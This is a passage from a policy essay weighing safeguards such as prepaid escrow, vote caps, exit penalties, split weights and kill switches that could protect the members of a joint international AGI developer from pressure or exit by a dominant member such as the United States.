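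The June order is not evidence that the United States would do this, because the United States was not using it to bargain with European governments, and at first American customers lost access too. A treaty could also exempt the developer from its members' export controls, a protection Anthropic did not have. But Anthropic shut off both models within hours of getting the letter, while leaving a treaty takes months even when the notice period is short.

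### Which safeguards would help

The safeguards in the published plans, and some borrowed from older organizations, protect against different kinds of pressure. The ratings below are judgments based on the scenario:

| Safeguard | Withheld payment | Exit | Exit and a national program | Access order by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid money | Strong until it runs out | Buys time | Little | None |
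| Sales revenue | Strong | Some | Little | None |
| Automatic loss of votes | Some | None | None | None |
| Exit penalties | None | Some | Little | None |
| Dispersed compute | Little | Strong | Some | Only if the operators are abroad too |
| Split weights | None | Some | Delays it | Little |
| Kill switches | None | Some | Some | None |
| Cap on any one share | Strong | Some | Little | None |

The simplest protection is prepayment. Before the developer ordered any chips, members would put their contributions into an escrow account, and an independent bank would release the money on a fixed schedule. UNESCO had a very small version of this, because its two departing members had advanced it $8 million. Prepaying the American contribution to the developer would take $52 billion for one year, or $208 billion for the four-year life of an AI chip.

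Congress might refuse to pay that much in advance, since it usually approves spending one year at a time. Costs could also rise faster than the reserve, as they did at ITER. And the account would have to be held where the American government could not freeze it.

Sales revenue would make the developer less dependent on any government, as it did for Intelsat. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a good precedent because AGI would also have mainly commercial uses. But an access order like the one in June would cut off customers and the revenue they bring. Depending on sales would also give the developer a reason to release models early, which would put it on the American side of the scenario's dispute over safety tests.

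A rule that takes away a debtor's votes would have to apply automatically, like the UN's Article 19, but with a much shorter limit. Under the UN's two-year limit, the United States could withhold almost $104 billion before it lost its vote. A 60-day limit would reduce that to about $8.5 billion.

Losing its vote would matter more to the United States at the developer than in the UN General Assembly, because it would lose control of something valuable. That makes the penalty a better deterrent, but a country that has already lost its vote has less reason to stay, so a dispute about payment could lead it to leave. The other members would also have to be willing to apply the rule, and in 1964 the General Assembly was not.

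Exit penalties have the same enforcement problem. Suppose a country forfeited its shares when it left. After three years the United States would have put in $156 billion, but it could use its laws to keep the chips on its own territory. In practice, it would forfeit only the chips abroad and its share of future profits.

Founders could also restrict when members may leave. Finke notes that a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons until the war is over, though no member has yet tried to leave. A joint developer could similarly restrict withdrawal in the months before and after it completed AGI, when members would be most tempted to leave.

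However, very strict terms may backfire. Finke argues that a state that feels too tightly bound is more likely to break an agreement. ITER's penalties have so far helped keep its members in, but none could have gained a decisive military advantage by leaving. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons program after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Dispersed compute would leave the remaining members with some compute of their own. ITER and CERN each depend on a single site, so neither is a precedent for dispersal. The newest methods of training one model across several countries are still unproven at the largest scale. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also note that Europe has only about a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States.

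The order of June 2026 exposed another weakness in dispersed compute. Anthropic had to turn off its models everywhere because American law applied to the company wherever its servers were. Forethought's plan provides data centers abroad, but to be safe from such an order, the developer would also need a non-American company to run them and enough staff who could keep working without American permission.

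Splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders would protect stored copies, but it would not stop engineers from training a new model. Cryptographers have split secret keys this way for decades, though not to protect something governments would want as badly as AGI. Splitting the weights also creates a new kind of leverage. If six of the nine founders must agree to unlock the weights, any four can keep the developer from using its own model.

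Kill switches would let the founders shut down data centers that a host tried to seize. If any founder could use them alone, the United States would gain leverage, because it could threaten to turn off the data centers in the other eight countries. If several founders had to act together, a host might have time to copy the weights and disconnect the switch before they did. None of the older joint projects had anything comparable. Finke assumes that countries will not be able to shut down one another's AI, but hopes they eventually will be.

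Capping any one country's share would address the problem most directly. The UN caps a member's share at 22 percent, and Intelsat's permanent agreements limited the American vote to 40 percent. If the United States paid slightly less than a third of the costs and had the same share of the votes, it could no longer block major decisions by itself. The other owners would also have to pay only about one and a half times as much to replace its contribution.

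But with a cap, the others would have to pay about $60 billion a year from the beginning instead of $38 billion, whether or not the United States ever made a threat. Founders may not be willing to pay that much. At ELDO, Britain had to give up its proposed cap to get the others to join. The United States might also refuse to join a project it could not control.

Capping shares would not help much if the project could not go ahead without a particular country. Finke describes an agreement that limits AI development until a global AI project exists. If the project had to include a named state, that state would have considerable influence over how long the limits lasted, even if it never paid anything.

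### Whether rules can restrain a powerful member

Political scientists disagree about how much any of these rules would matter. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, argue that rules can help balance power between members, and that seeing organizations as puppets of the great powers is too simple. In their view, weak states have the most influence when an organization is being founded, because they can refuse to join unless they get protection. They examined the founding treaties of organizations created between 1945 and 2005 and found that the distribution of power among the founders affected whether a treaty gave members a veto or a right to leave.

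Intelsat supports this view. The United States had agreed to negotiate, and in the 1970s it accepted a smaller vote even though it was still far ahead in satellites. Britain threatened to leave CERN over a budget cut it wanted, and got a better dues formula but not the cut. Good rules can also provide time, which is especially valuable in AI, and six months would be enough in the dispute over safety tests.

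The opposing view is that rules last only while they suit those powerful enough to ignore them. Randall Stone's work on the IMF suggests that powerful states accept rules partly because they can get around them when the stakes are high, as they would be with control of AGI. The General Assembly gave up enforcing Article 19 when the debtor was the Soviet Union. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took an action that its own published opinions suggested it had no power to take. If an administration can set aside its own legal position over a weekend, a treaty clause might not delay it for long.

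Both arguments fit part of the evidence. Rules have worked best on members that wanted to stay and were arguing about terms, as Britain was at CERN, and have done much less to keep governments that had decided to leave. The main disagreement is therefore about how much the United States would need the other founders. If it depended on their chipmaking machines and engineers for each new generation of AI, it would have reason to respect rules that kept them cooperating. If it could build AGI with what it already had, it would know when it signed the rules that they would constrain it much less.

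Forethought makes a related argument about getting the United States to join. Under its plan, the United States would give up little because it would still control most decisions, so the other countries' threats might not need to be very credible. That is probably true, but terms that require so little of the United States are also unlikely to protect the other countries much.

### Leaving as protection against a dangerous monopoly

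There is also a serious argument for giving members of a joint AI developer the right to leave, especially if nobody else may build advanced AI. If the developer became reckless, or if one government used it to dominate the others, members could not turn to a competitor, but a right to leave would at least let them withdraw their money, chips and engineers. Forethought itself lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralizing AI development.

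Countries have asked for this protection before. Daßler and colleagues describe how the Eastern European states about to join the European Union demanded and won a right to leave, because they expected to be outvoted. Such a right can also make governments more honest. Helfer points out that a government that announces its departure opens itself to scrutiny and shows more respect for the law than one that stays and secretly cheats. With AI, secret cheating might mean a hidden training run.

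One reply is that the right to leave would mostly protect the country that needed it least. In a simple version of the model by Daßler and colleagues, a state that leaves returns to its position before the organization existed. If membership is worth 10 to a small founder and its old position was worth 0, the majority can impose losses of up to 10 before the founder leaves. But a successful AI monopoly could make a state outside it much worse off than before. If leaving would put the founder at minus 20, the majority could impose losses of up to 30. New Zealand would have the same legal right to leave as the United States but would get far less protection from it.

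How much the right to leave is worth after AGI is built depends on what AGI turns out to do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could become extremely powerful compared with the rest of the world if AI then improved very quickly, for a long time, and without much outside help. Nobody knows whether that will happen. If it does, the right to leave would be most valuable before AGI is complete and might be almost worthless afterwards.

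Another reply is that one country's exit can hurt the countries that stay. Daßler and colleagues note that exit clauses do little harm when an organization benefits only its members, but can undermine one that benefits everyone. Preventing a race to build AGI benefits everyone, and one powerful country could end that benefit by leaving. Scher and colleagues want high barriers to exit because they fear that others would follow the first country out. Finke would include a right to withdraw only because some country outside the agreement might be able to build advanced AI.

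A critic's departure might also make a reckless developer worse. If the four founders that wanted more safety tests left in protest, the United States would have fewer opponents and could release the model sooner. Albert Hirschman warned of the same effect in ordinary organizations.

Founders could let a member stop funding the developer and withdraw its staff, but keep it bound by the ban on training advanced models elsewhere. A normal exit clause would end both obligations together. Separating them would let a government refuse to take part in something it considered dangerous without starting a race. The United States could still break the ban, but it could no longer claim that the treaty allowed it to.

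A veto could give a member some of the same leverage as a right to leave. Daßler and colleagues found that the two can substitute for each other, and a veto would be more useful than an exit right to a small country with no better alternative. Forethought's requirement that six founders agree would already give any four of them a shared veto. Those four could use it to stop the release of an unsafe model, but they could also use it to block stricter safety rules.
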